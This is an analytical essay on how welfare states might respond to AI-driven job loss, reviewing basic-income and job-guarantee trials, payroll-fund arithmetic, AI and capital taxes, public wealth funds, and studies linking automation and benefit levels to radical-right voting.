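The results of the German and American trials differ most on wellbeing. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, combined mental health, purpose in life and life satisfaction into one index. The German recipients gained 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th to about the 65th percentile, and the gain was still 0.36 18 months after the last payment. The recipients saved about a third of the money, gave away 7 to 8%, slept longer and saw more of their friends. In the American trial, the researchers could rule out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations.

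Bohmann and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how much control recipients had over the money. American recipients lived in households of three on average and probably had to share, while every German recipient lived alone when the trial began. Germany's near-universal health insurance and stronger safety net may also have helped, since recipients there could spend the money on changing their lives instead of saving it for medical bills. No trial has tested either explanation directly.

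### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose one large factory had closed. They described how unemployment took away people's daily structure and sense of purpose along with their wages. Researchers of that period generally found that unemployment left people apathetic rather than politically radical.

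In October 2020 the regional employment service returned to the same municipality, Gramatneusiedl, and offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. The program ran until March 2024. Kasy and Lehner helped design it and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). Participants spent about eight weeks in preparatory training. The employment service then subsidized a job with an ordinary employer or, if participants couldn't find one, offered them work at a new social enterprise. People there renovated furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. Participants could refuse a job and keep their benefits, but everyone who received an offer accepted it. Of the 112 people eligible, 80 found work, 45 of them at the social enterprise.

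The researchers split the first 62 participants into matched pairs and randomly chose one member of each pair to start four months earlier. While the second group waited, the first group scored higher on a survey of what work provides besides pay, especially on activity and social recognition. They also reported greater economic security and wellbeing, but their anxiety, depression and physical health had not clearly changed. Only about 42 people answered these questions, so the survey could have missed moderate effects.

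Over three and a half years, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people in nearby towns. Most of the extra days were in subsidized jobs, but days in unsubsidized jobs also rose, from 169 to 198.

Economists worry that a guaranteed job will make people search less while they wait for it, or that public jobs will replace ordinary ones. Kasy and Lehner compared Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of similar towns that had followed the same unemployment trend for ten years. People who had been out of work for less than nine months found jobs faster there than in the other towns, and short-term unemployment did not rise. Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points. Total unemployment also seemed to fall, by about one percentage point, but roughly a third of the comparison towns had larger falls relative to their own benchmarks,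 so that result could be chance.

The 2025 working paper concluded that participants' extra income fully matched what the program cost. The version a journal accepted the next year, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), puts the cost at €237 per participant per month and the income gain at €102. The case for the program therefore depends on whether a steadier daily routine, recognition and a sense of being useful are worth the remaining €135. That seems cheap, mainly because the participants had already been drawing benefits.

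### What the trials can't show about mass displacement

The German researchers excluded anyone receiving long-term unemployment benefits, because the government would have deducted the new payment. The trial therefore shows mainly that people with jobs don't quit when they receive a modest extra income. It provides little evidence of how a copywriter would live on the same payment if no one was hiring copywriters. Finland did pay unemployed people, but its economy was growing and unemployment was falling.

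A trial is also too small to affect wages, prices or taxes. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner argue in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) that a national basic income would strengthen workers' bargaining position, because someone who can afford to leave a bad job can demand better pay. But if software can do the job, the threat to leave gives a worker much less bargaining power, whatever their fallback income.

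Nobody's taxes went up to pay for the German trial. A national scheme would need higher taxes, which could change how much people work even if the payment itself didn't. The payments were also temporary, which could skew the results in either direction. Recipients may have kept jobs they would have left if the money had been permanent, or taken time off because they knew it would end. Alaska's dividend is the best evidence on lasting payments, since the state has paid it to nearly all residents for more than forty years. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it did not reduce overall employment but did increase part-time work. However, a year's dividend is roughly what the American trial paid in one to three months.

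Marienthal was an unusually good place for a job guarantee because only a few dozen people needed work in an area with about 4,000 workers. At 20% unemployment, the same area would have 800 people to employ and would soon run out of projects like refurbishing museums. When Sweden rapidly expanded subsidized jobs in the 1990s, those jobs displaced ordinary ones. Marienthal's participants had also been unemployed for about four and a half of the previous ten years. They earned the minimum under Austria's collective agreements, roughly €1,500 a month, which was less than half the local average. A software developer would probably see a guaranteed job at that pay as a last resort.

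### Bruenig's case for familiar programs

Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing People's Policy Project, thinks no new program is needed to deal with AI's effects on the distribution of income and wealth. In *AI could destroy the labor market*, Bruenig (2026) argues that well-established social democratic policies "will work perfectly fine" for these effects. He separates them from AI's direct effects, such as students using it to cheat, which are hard to predict and may each need their own remedy. In an earlier post, quoted by the blog Interfluidity, he proposed narrowing the gap between high and low wages through collective bargaining, spreading income from capital more widely, and supporting people without jobs through the welfare state. Jacobin's *The Solution to AI-Driven Job Displacement Is a Robust Welfare State* made a similar case in 2023.

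Productive technology should make such a welfare state easier to afford. A firm replaces workers with AI because the AI does the same work for less, so the country can produce at least as much as before, with people free to do other things. The money to support the displaced workers exists, but it belongs to the owners of the technology until the government taxes it.

How well this works depends on how fast the economy grows. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) compares three forecasts. In the most cautious one, AI replaces few tasks, growth is 2.1% and wages fall to 56.6% of national income. The government would have to transfer 2.7% of GDP to make up for the lost wages. In the middle forecast, AI also creates new tasks for people, growth is 4.1%, and workers gain without any transfer. In the most dramatic one, wages fall to 22.9% of national income, but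 the economy grows by about 10% a year. The economy would have to be about 2.5 times as large for total wages to recover in absolute terms, which takes nine or ten years at that rate. The affordability argument is persuasive for the years after that. It is weaker for the decade before, and weakest if AI replaces many people but costs only slightly less than they did.

Advocates of a new universal payment think the old programs will be too slow. *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026), from BIEN, an international network that promotes basic income, points out that US employers blamed AI for 87,714 job cuts in the first five months of 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. That is a sharp increase, but the cuts still equal only about 2% of new unemployment claims, which existing programs could handle easily.

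A better argument for a universal payment is that it would leave fewer people out. The British developer with £20,000 in savings, the Texas parents below the poverty line and the German graduate who has never had a job are all excluded from systems that cover others. Bruenig's approach could cover each of them with a type of program that some country already runs. However, most of those programs don't exist in the United States, and Denmark and Finland have recently cut theirs. The practical disagreement is whether one universal scheme would be easier to pass than a dozen separate reforms.

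The cost of a universal payment depends on how one counts it. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP. But most people would return part or all of it in tax. If the payment is B and everyone pays an extra tax at rate t on their income:

net gain = B − (t × income)

With B at $12,000 and t at 20%, a person with no income gains $12,000, someone on $30,000 gains $6,000, and someone on $60,000 breaks even. A means-tested benefit of $12,000 that shrinks by 20 cents for every dollar earned would leave everyone below $60,000 with the same amount as the basic income. The universal version requires no application and carries less stigma, but the government has to collect and pay out much more money. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues that a basic income would need a huge budget and a new system,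 whereas unemployment insurance already exists in all 50 states. But unemployment insurance runs out, and a lasting payment is meant to solve that problem.

A basic income of $1,000 a month also replaces only 13% of the salary of a designer who earned $90,000. In Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, Molly Kinder of Brookings asks why anyone would still police the streets or staff hospitals if everyone received enough to replace a software engineer's salary. No trial has tested a payment near that size. Kinder prefers wage insurance for older workers, white-collar apprenticeships paid for by companies that cut young staff, and public job creation if good jobs become scarce.

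### What people lose besides the pay

Jahoda later identified five things that work gives people besides income: a structure for the day, contact with others, a shared purpose, social status and regular activity. Critics of basic income argue that a check provides none of them. An essay in Democracy Journal rejects both basic income and Alaska-style dividends in favor of keeping people in purposeful work. Anthropic likewise calls financial support for displaced workers necessary but not sufficient.

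*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, compares groups of people who don't work or don't need to. Losing a job involuntarily harms life satisfaction and mental health by more than the lost income explains, and the harm grows with time. Most lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. But retirees tend to do well if they chose to stop, and volunteering can replace some of what they gave up. Chan and colleagues conclude that cash is valuable but far from enough on its own, and that having a choice matters more than whether people work.

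The German trial doesn't necessarily contradict them, because it measured the effect of cash on top of work, whereas a displaced person would receive cash instead of work. The cash made recipients feel that their lives had more purpose, but nearly all of them still had jobs, and Bohmann and colleagues think this probably contributed to the gains.

Unemployed people often feel better once they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same, apparently because nobody expects a retired person to have a job. Early retirement might therefore protect a displaced 62-year-old's wellbeing better than years of formal job search. The expectation to work could weaken if a large part of the population stopped working. But AI seems more likely to displace workers in some occupations than in all of them, and people who lose their jobs while their neighbors still go to work would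 still feel that expectation fully.

Guaranteed jobs have their own risks. In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. These jobs can sustain high wellbeing, but they also make people unwilling to accept private-sector pay and leave them dependent on the state. Kasy and Lehner favor combining a basic income for everyone with guaranteed jobs for the long-term unemployed. This fits the evidence from the two trials, though they helped to run both.

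In May 2026, Representative Greg Casar proposed in The American Prospect a much larger jobs program modeled on Franklin Roosevelt's. A tax on AI companies would pay for it, and the government would adjust the rate to keep unemployment from rising. Adjusting the rate would give the program more money when displacement accelerated, but it would make the tax hard for companies to predict.

### The contribution rate that balances an insurance fund

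Most unemployment insurance relies on contributions from wages, so a person who loses a job starts drawing benefits and stops paying in. Suppose a fund pays each unemployed person a share r of the average wage w and collects contributions at rate t on all wages. The labor force has L people, and a share u of them are unemployed.

benefits = r × w × u × L

contributions = t × w × (1 − u) × L

The fund balances when the two are equal. The w and the L cancel out, leaving:

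t = r × u / (1 − u)

The table shows the result for a benefit worth 60% of pay, roughly the German rate, and for one worth 12%, the British rate for an average earner.

| Unemployment rate | Workers per unemployed person | Contribution rate, 60% benefit | Contribution rate, 12% benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 4 | 15.0% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 25.7% | 5.1% |

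The formula rests on several simplifying assumptions:

- every unemployed person gets the benefit for as long as they are out of work
- they used to earn the same, on average, as people who still have jobs
- contributions apply to all wages, with no ceiling
- the fund has no reserves, debts or other costs
- neither wages nor employment react to the contribution rate

The first assumption makes the system look more expensive than it is. With Germany's current numbers of recipients and contributors, a 60% benefit needs a contribution of only 1.7%. The actual contribution of 2.6% also pays for training, short-time work and the agency's staff. The fund is affordable partly because it covers only about a third of the unemployed.

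The last assumption probably understates the system's cost. If AI also lowers the pay of people who keep their jobs, contributions fall while benefits still reflect the old wages. At 20% unemployment, a 10% pay cut would raise the necessary contribution rate from 15% to 16.7%. The higher rate could also encourage further displacement, because it makes employing people more expensive relative to software, on which no contribution is due. A fund can use reserves and borrowing to cover a shortfall during a recession, but these can't cover the shortfall from a permanent loss of jobs.

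The strain on payroll funding therefore depends on the type of welfare state. Britain could pay for its unemployment benefit even at very high unemployment because the benefit is so small. Corporatist welfare states are much more vulnerable because their benefits are larger and funded mainly from wages.

### Taxes that don't depend on wages

Moving the cost to general taxation helps only if the taxes reach income other than wages. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of the Social Contract*, from the UN research institute UNRISD, points out that payroll contributions and personal income taxes both depend heavily on wage employment. Pensions and health insurance are also vulnerable, because today's workers pay for today's retirees and patients. In Inter Press Service's *AI Will Destabilize Jobs, the Middle Class and the Welfare State*, Isabel Ortiz and Bill Shoulder expect governments to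 respond with benefit cuts and higher consumption taxes. Both articles treat the IMF's estimate that a third of jobs in rich countries face a high risk of displacement almost as a forecast of losses.

Funding the cautious forecast's transfer of 2.7% of GDP by taxing only wages would require a rate of 4.8% if wages are 56.6% of national income and 11.8% if they are 22.9%. A tax on all income would need a rate of 2.7% in both cases. Consumption taxes such as VAT also reach people who live on profits, but only when those people spend, and these taxes take a larger share of income from poor households.

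Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that if AI becomes able to do every essential task, only income from capital will be a reliable base for redistribution. In their model, production needs physical capital and thinking, and either people or AI can supply the thinking. Once AI can supply all of it cheaply, computers and robots become the scarce input, and their owners receive a growing share of all income, eventually close to 100%. Stock ownership is already more concentrated than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one person has everything, American income before redistribution scores 0.42 and ownership of publicly traded stock scores more than 0.9. Growiec and his coauthors favor either giving everyone a stake in capital or paying a basic income out of capital taxes. Their argument is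 much weaker while AI remains a tool that people use, because wages then keep a stable share of income.

Taxes on AI itself have become popular in American politics. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) lists several proposals from this year. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, the unit of text that AI models process. DuckDuckGo's founder, Gabriel Weinberg, proposed a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, with the proceeds reserved for displaced workers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei raised the idea of a 3% levy on revenue from models. The rationale is that taxes make up about a third of the cost of employing someone in rich countries, while the profit from an AI doing the same job is taxed much less.

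A fixed charge per token would be badly designed. The price of tokens has been falling about 200-fold a year. At that rate, a charge that started at 5% of the price would be ten times the price a year later. Providers also decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could report fewer of them. A percentage of revenue avoids both problems but raises little at first. For every $100 billion in sales, a 3% levy brings in $3 billion, enough to pay $12,000 a year to 250,000 people. If the levy applied only to American providers, customers could switch to foreign ones.

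Wossnig simulates which taxes would still raise revenue in a country that buys its AI from abroad. Part of the income from automation is an ordinary return on machines, and the rest is a license fee for the AI model. In his model, the fee is about an eighth of national output and goes abroad. Corporate, robot and token taxes raise little from it, so the importing country has to tax the provider's local sales or withhold part of the payment before it leaves. The United States keeps the fee and can collect revenue from it by taxing its own wealthy residents. By this account, Germany, Denmark and Britain would find it harder to fund support for displaced workers than the United States, which has the largest source of revenue but some of the weakest benefits.

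In the same simulation, a wealth tax cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, while an income tax that paid for a basic income barely changed it. No country's wealth is spread nearly that evenly, so the ranking of the taxes is more credible than the numbers. When the simulated government promised a basic income without enough tax revenue, its debt grew without limit. In a July 2026 paper, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner analyze four AI scenarios for the US budget and recommend policies that would work in any of them. A broad tax on capital income fits that advice better than a token tax, because it would still raise money if AI turned out to matter less than expected.

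### Public wealth funds

Governments can also own part of the capital instead of taxing it. Alaska has put some of its oil income into a public fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Fortune (2026) reports that the dividend peaked at more than $3,200 in 2022 and is $1,200 for 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a national fund for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have also suggested public wealth funds, according to Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. Ioana Marinescu, an economist who studied Alaska's dividend, proposes a "Digital Dividend" of unconditional cash funded by a small tax on the digital sector (Empiricrafting, *Ioana Marinescu on insuring workers*).

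A fund that holds shares in AI companies would tend to earn more when AI displaced more people, provided that those companies kept the profits. If it paid out 4% of its value a year, it would need $300,000 per person to provide a basic income of $1,000 a month. For all American adults, that comes to about $81 trillion, or around two and a half times the country's annual output. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has put $27 billion into companies such as Intel and U.S. Steel, Fortune reports. That is about $80 per resident, which would provide each of them with about $3 a year at the same payout rate.

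A country that imports its AI could still buy shares in the foreign companies that sell it, to recover some of the license fees it can't tax. Norway's oil fund already owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Its payouts go into the government budget and cover a fifth or more of spending, including hospitals and unemployment benefits. Alaska also uses much of its fund's income for public services, and its politicians argue every year about how much should go to residents as cash.

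## Robots and radical-right voting in Western Europe

Taxes and public funds can support displaced workers only as long as voters elect governments that keep these policies, and automation may change how people vote. Support for the radical right, meaning nationalist, anti-immigration parties that campaign against the political establishment, has grown in most of Western Europe since the 1990s. Industrial robots seem to account for part of the growth. If good benefits weaken this effect, the choice of welfare regime matters for political stability as well as for household incomes. Researchers have tested this in several ways and found conflicting results.

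### How much robots add to the radical-right vote

*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) linked robot adoption to individuals' votes in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. The votes come from the European Social Survey, which asks people which party they voted for in the last national election. Exposure to robots was harder to measure, because automation may already have changed which jobs people hold. A man who would have built cars in 1980 may now wait tables, so his current occupation would make him look unexposed to robots.

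Anelli and colleagues therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread:

exposure = pace of robot adoption × sum over occupations of (probability of working in that occupation × how easily machines can do it)

The probabilities depend on the person's age, sex and education, and on the jobs that existed in the region before robots were introduced. The pace of robot adoption is measured for the person's country in a given year. In an invented example, a young man who left school at 16 might have had a 40% chance of factory work, with an automation score of 0.9, and a 60% chance of other work, with a score of 0.2. His weighted sum is 0.48. A woman with a degree in the same region, with only a 5% chance of factory work, gets 0.24. Each sum is then multiplied by the pace of adoption, so if their country starts installing robots twice as fast, both results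 double, and so does the gap between them.

A country may install robots quickly for reasons that also affect its elections. To address this, *We Were the Robots* (2019), the working paper behind the article, predicts each country's robot adoption from the pace of adoption in other countries, much as the American and German studies of robots and jobs did.

People at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked. The average probability in the sample was around 5%. Inkstick Media's *Italian job part II* (2022) quotes another figure from the paper, an increase of 2.8 points on a baseline of 4.8%. By either measure, exposure to robots raised the probability of voting for the radical right by more than half the average.

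The gap between the most and least exposed people was a little over 3 points in Lombardy in 2006 and up to 6.5 points in the north of France in 2002, where exposure to robots varied more among workers. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

The results held after the researchers adjusted for opposition to immigration, traditional values and worries about social status. The effect of robots is still hard to isolate, because the measure starts from people's age, sex, education and region, which also predict radical-right voting for other reasons. In *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* (Dolan, 2022), Piero Stanig says that labor market distress is one of several causes and not necessarily the main one. Robots alone could hardly have raised a party's share of the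 vote from 5% to 20%.

The method is unusually relevant to AI because it counts people who never got the factory job that someone like them would once have had, as well as those who lost one. AI's effects on jobs have so far appeared mainly in reduced hiring of beginners, so a study that looked only at layoffs would miss most of the people affected.

### Threatened but still getting by

The voters whom automation moves to the radical right tend to be getting by financially rather than poor. *The "Losers of Automation"* (Im, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) used the same survey for 11 countries, including people's descriptions of their household finances. Among those who said they were "coping on present income", people at higher risk of automation were more likely to vote for the radical right and less likely to vote for the main center-right parties. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW)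 in London adds in its summary of the research that people already in real hardship were more politically apathetic instead.

This complicates any plan to ease political discontent with better benefits. A bookkeeper who is getting by but worries about next year isn't drawing unemployment insurance and may never do so. A better benefit would reassure her only if she knew about it, expected to qualify and thought it would pay enough.

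Left-wing parties usually promise more help to people who lose out, so it is not obvious why such voters would turn right. Exposure to robots also raised support for the radical left, but the effect was only a third as strong as for the radical right. In the working paper, Anelli and colleagues found no gain for left parties overall, and perhaps a loss for the mainstream left. They suggest that promises of compensation became less credible after the financial crisis left governments short of money, and that center-left and center-right parties had moved closer together on welfare. They also note that the radical right promised broad protection, and that some of its proposals would tax companies that install robots.

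Voters may also blame immigrants or foreign competitors for the effects of automation, because it is easier to be angry at them than at a machine. Gallego and Kurer (2022) suggest that people may misjudge what is changing the economy. In an experiment described in the working paper, participants deciding whom a company should lay off chose more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was ordinary restructuring.

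Stanig suspects that the decline of unions matters too, because unions used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025) reports that union membership fell in the regions more exposed to robots, based on data from 15 countries between 2002 and 2018. Research summarized by the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2025), a German foundation close to the unions, found that employees with a real say at work are less likely to vote for the far right. German works councils might therefore support political stability in a way that welfare benefits can't, though the finding may partly reflect that contented employees are more likely to feel they have a say.

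### Robots and the 2016 American election

The best-known American study, Frey, Berger and Chen's *Political Machinery* (2018), compared changes in the Republican vote share in local areas with increases in exposure to robots in the years just before each election. Areas that had gained more robots moved further toward Donald Trump. The researchers calculated that the Democrats would have won the electoral college if robot adoption had been 2% lower between 2011 and 2015.

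This claim depends as much on how close the election was as on robots. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, and without them he would have lost. Almost anything that moved a small share of votes in those states could have changed the result, so the calculation is weak evidence of how large the robots' effect was.

Total employment figures can hide the workers who lose from automation. *Automation After the Assembly Line* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) studies how an earlier kind of automation, the computer-controlled machine tools that spread through American factories from the 1970s, affected jobs. It does not examine voting. Total employment rose in the industries most exposed to the tools, with the strongest gains in unionized jobs. But college-educated workers got the additional work, while workers with less education lost some of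 theirs.

Neither study tests whether government support changes how people react. The closest American evidence comes from research on trade aid, which found that Trump did slightly worse where officials had approved more applications.

### Unemployed voters and the size of the benefit

The strongest case that benefits reduce radical-right voting comes from Vlandas and Halikiopoulou (2022), *Welfare state policies and far right party support*. They combined seven rounds of the European Social Survey, starting in 2002, with social policy data from 14 Western European countries, and counted votes for 19 radical-right parties. Their statistical model predicts how likely a person is to vote for one of these parties at different levels of unemployment benefit.

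At the lowest benefit level in the sample, an unemployed person's predicted chance of voting for the radical right is almost 25%, against less than 15% for someone with a job. At the highest level, the two are indistinguishable. The contrast was sharper among people who had ever been unemployed for more than three months, and clearer still when the analysis accounted for how many people the benefit covered. The coverage result matters for displaced graduates and freelancers because a high replacement rate doesn't help people who can't claim the benefit.

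The predicted levels are well above the 5% average in the robot study, so they shouldn't be read as real vote shares. The narrowing gap is more informative. Vlandas and Halikiopoulou found similar patterns elsewhere:

- Among people who were permanently sick or disabled, the difference from other voters shrank as sickness benefits rose.
- Among pensioners, the chance of voting for the radical right fell as pensions became more generous, while it hardly changed for everyone else.
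- Parents were slightly more likely than non-parents to support the radical right where family spending was below about 0.8% of GDP, and less likely where it was higher.

Stronger job protection was also associated with lower support for the radical right. This held both for permanent employees, whom it protects, and for temporary workers, whom it might have hurt. *Left to Right* explains why one might expect the opposite. Where the law strongly protects permanent staff but the state spends little on training, people stuck outside secure employment may expect to stay there and turn to right-wing populists. Strict rules could also frustrate graduates who can't find a first job, as in France and Germany. The results for temporary workers are some evidence against this argument, but they aren't decisive, because these workers have at least been hired.

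This evidence comes from comparisons between countries and over time, and generous countries differ from others in many ways. Even if the relationship is causal, the direct effect on an election is modest. If 8% of voters are unemployed and better benefits lower their support for the radical right by ten percentage points, its share of the total vote falls by 0.8 percentage points. Benefits could have a larger effect only if they also reassured people who still have jobs. Vlandas and Halikiopoulou find lower overall support for the radical right where unemployment benefits are higher, but the evidence on workers exposed to technology is less encouraging.

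### Workers who still have their jobs

Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, pooled 20 waves of the International Social Survey Programme to compare countries that had responded to industrial decline with early retirement, more public services, or labor market regulation. People exposed to technological change were more likely than others to vote for the mainstream left, and also more likely to vote for right-wing populists. The amount of compensation made little difference to how they voted. Where spending and regulation did matter, exposed workers voted more for both the left and right-wing populists.

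The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem because they cover different people. Vlandas and Halikiopoulou's clearest results concern people who have lost work and receive a payment, whereas most of the exposed workers in Gingrich's study still earned a wage.

Bergman's *Labour market policies and support for populist radical right parties* supports this reading. It covers only employees on permanent contracts in 14 Western European countries between 2014 and 2018. Among them, national spending on benefits per unemployed person was unrelated to radical-right voting, whatever the risks of their occupation. Strict job protection was associated with less support for the radical right, but the difference was smaller for workers whose skills were hard to use elsewhere, who may have had the most to lose if that protection were removed.

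Higher spending on active labor market policy was associated with more support for the radical right among most groups of workers, even though Denmark and Sweden use it to make displacement bearable. Bergman attributes this to the way many radical-right parties divide society into people who work and people who live off them. Permanent employees may see a large program for job seekers as money for people who live off their work. Bergman also reports that radical-right voters were about twice as likely as others to strongly oppose moving money from unemployment benefits to education for the unemployed.

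This result is tentative because it rests on so few countries. Denmark and Sweden spend a lot on job programs and have had successful radical-right parties, mainly because of immigration, so these two countries could account for much of the pattern. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a policy that helps displaced workers will also please their former colleagues.

### When redistribution pulls voters both ways

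In *Cushion or Catalyst?*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Köppl-Turyna (2018) tested whether a generous welfare state makes the radical right less attractive to vulnerable people by protecting them, or strengthens its appeal by giving people more to defend against newcomers. Political scientists call the wish to reserve benefits for natives "welfare chauvinism".

The researchers used answers from about 14,700 people in the 2014 and 2016 rounds of the European Social Survey. They measured redistribution (R) as the share by which taxes and benefits reduce income inequality. If the Gini coefficient is 0.50 before taxes and benefits and 0.35 after them, R is 0.30. H is 1 for people who find it difficult to live on their income and 0 for everyone else. Leaving out the other variables, one of their equations is:

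log-odds of preferring the populist party to the social democrats = 5.6 × R + 2.4 × H − 8.1 × (R × H)

For comfortable people, H is 0 and only the first term remains, so raising R from 0.30 to 0.40 multiplies their odds of preferring the populists by about 1.75. For people in difficulty, the effect of R is 5.6 − 8.1 = −2.5, so the same increase multiplies their odds by about 0.78. In this sample, more redistribution goes with less populist support among people in difficulty, whom it helps most, but with more support among the comfortable majority.

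Part of the reason may be that redistribution makes immigration matter to more voters. In countries with weak welfare states, populist voters were mostly people with very strong views against immigration, while in countries with strong welfare states, people with more moderate views also voted for these parties.

Ennser-Jedenastik and Köppl-Turyna warn that their sample has few countries, so the finding about the majority is shaky. Their list of parties is also broader than in the other studies. It includes Italy's Five Star Movement, which isn't a radical-right party, as well as Hungary's Fidesz and Poland's Law and Justice, which both governed during the period. People may prefer a governing party because they like its record on benefits, rather than as a protest against the establishment.

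Radical-right parties' welfare promises matter too. *The varying logics for supporting populist right-wing welfare politics* (Loxbo, 2022) compared seven corporatist countries with four social-democratic Nordic ones between 2002 and 2018. It rated each radical-right manifesto on a scale from nationalism with benefit cuts to nationalism with benefit increases. In corporatist countries, people who were unemployed, sick or disabled were more likely to vote for these parties the more the manifestos promised to expand welfare. A large move toward expansion raised the probability by about 10 percentage points. In the Nordic countries, the same group was slightly less likely to vote for these parties as they promised more welfare, though the evidence was weak.

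Loxbo found that Nordic voters who were skeptical of immigration responded to promises to protect the welfare state, especially when immigration was high. This result became unreliable when Loxbo left out one of the four countries, and some other results weakened when the Netherlands or Belgium was moved to the social-democratic group.

Loxbo didn't test whether benefits reduce radical-right voting. The study does show why a popular welfare state doesn't automatically protect mainstream parties, since a radical-right party can also promise to defend it while saying immigrants should get less. Loxbo left out the liberal regime because radical-right parties had no lasting success in Britain and Ireland at the time.

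### Income, status and the kind of job

Benefits replace income, but not the status that came with a job. According to IFOW's summary, *Did state responses to automation matter for voters?*, Gingrich explains the split among exposed workers by arguing that losing money moves people to the left, while losing status moves them to the populist right. On this view, a displaced machine operator might vote for higher benefits if he is worried about rent, and for the radical right if he is angry that nobody respects his trade any more. The summary concludes that governments need to create new economic winners instead of only compensating losers.

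Unemployment may have little to do with the link between robots and radical-right voting, as Austria illustrates. Bekhtiar (2025) shows that the share of Austrians working in manufacturing fell by about 36% between 1975 and 2020, while the share with any job rose from 56.8% to 66.1%. Most people whose parents would have gone into a factory evidently found other work. In German districts with many robots, service jobs similarly made up for the lost factory jobs. Unemployment insurance pays out little in such cases, yet people can still feel that a secure career has disappeared.

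Money and status aren't fully separate, however. A permanent fall in pay is one of the things that lowers a person's standing, and wage insurance addresses it more directly than unemployment benefit does. No study has tested how wage insurance affects voting. Colantone, who co-wrote the robot study, is more hopeful about automation than about trade. Import competition ruined whole industrial districts, but firms that install robots are usually successful, so a government could use their profits to rebuild regional economies.

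### Cuts, Brexit and Denmark

Most of these studies compare how much countries pay in benefits. People may react more strongly when a government takes benefits away, and the best evidence comes from Britain, which cut many benefits for working-age people after 2010. Fetzer's *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019) uses differences in how hard the cuts hit each place. The estimated loss per working-age adult ranged from £914 a year in Blackpool to £177 in the City of London.

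Support for the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union, grew faster in the harder-hit districts once the cuts began. Fetzer estimates that austerity added about 3.5 to 12 points to the party's vote, depending on the election. He also followed individuals in a large household survey. People affected by particular cuts, such as a reduction in housing benefit for social tenants with a spare bedroom, moved toward the party compared with similar people who weren't affected. He calculates that support for leaving the EU in 2016 would have been up to 9.5 points lower without the cuts. Leave won with 51.9%, so a drop that large would have reversed the result.

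The districts that lost the most money to the cuts were also the poorest and had seen the most industrial decline, so they might have turned against the government anyway. The timing and the individual data make that less likely, but the upper estimate still seems high because the cuts did not affect many Leave voters. A more cautious reading is that austerity raised the anti-establishment vote by several points, which could have been enough to change the referendum result.

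Fetzer's account also suggests how automation and benefits might interact. People without qualifications had been losing ground in the British economy for decades, and benefits had made up part of their losses. When the government withdrew some of that support, their long-standing grievance became a political force. The same could happen with AI if a government responded to rising claims by cutting what each claimant gets.

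Denmark's 2010 decision to halve its benefit period doesn't fit this account neatly. After tens of thousands of people ran out of benefits, the radical-right Danish People's Party won 21.1% of the vote in 2015, up from 12.3% in 2011. But the party had voted for the cut, so it seems an unlikely choice for voters who wanted to punish those responsible. The Social Democrats led the government when people lost their benefits, and refugees were a major issue in the campaign.

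### Recent elections in four countries

A simple version of the cushioning theory would predict a weak radical right in Denmark and Sweden and a strong one in Britain. The German figures in the table come from *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe*, and the others are official national results.

| Country and regime | Parties counted | Earlier election | Later election |
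|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, corporatist | Alternative for Germany (AfD) | 10.4% (2021) | 20.8% (2025) |
| Sweden, social-democratic | Sweden Democrats | 17.5% (2018) | 20.5% (2022) |
| Denmark, social-democratic | Danish People's Party and smaller rivals | 12.9% (2019) | 14.4% (2022) |
| Britain, liberal | Brexit Party, later renamed Reform UK | 2.0% (2019) | 14.3% (2024) |

These vote shares show no sign that generous benefits keep the radical right small. Sweden's was higher than Britain's, and Germany's doubled in under four years while its unemployment insurance changed little. Austria, another corporatist country, had the largest share. Its Freedom Party rose from 16.2% in 2019 to 28.9% in 2024, although a corruption scandal had made the 2019 result unusually low. The Swedish and Danish figures predate both countries' 2026 elections.

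These numbers don't disprove the theory either. Generous benefits might have kept the Swedish figure from being even higher, and no one can observe Sweden without them. Election results also depend on factors unrelated to displacement. Britain's voting system discourages votes for small parties, and in 2019 the Brexit Party stood in fewer than half the seats. Denmark's Social Democrats adopted a strict immigration policy, which left the radical right less to campaign on.

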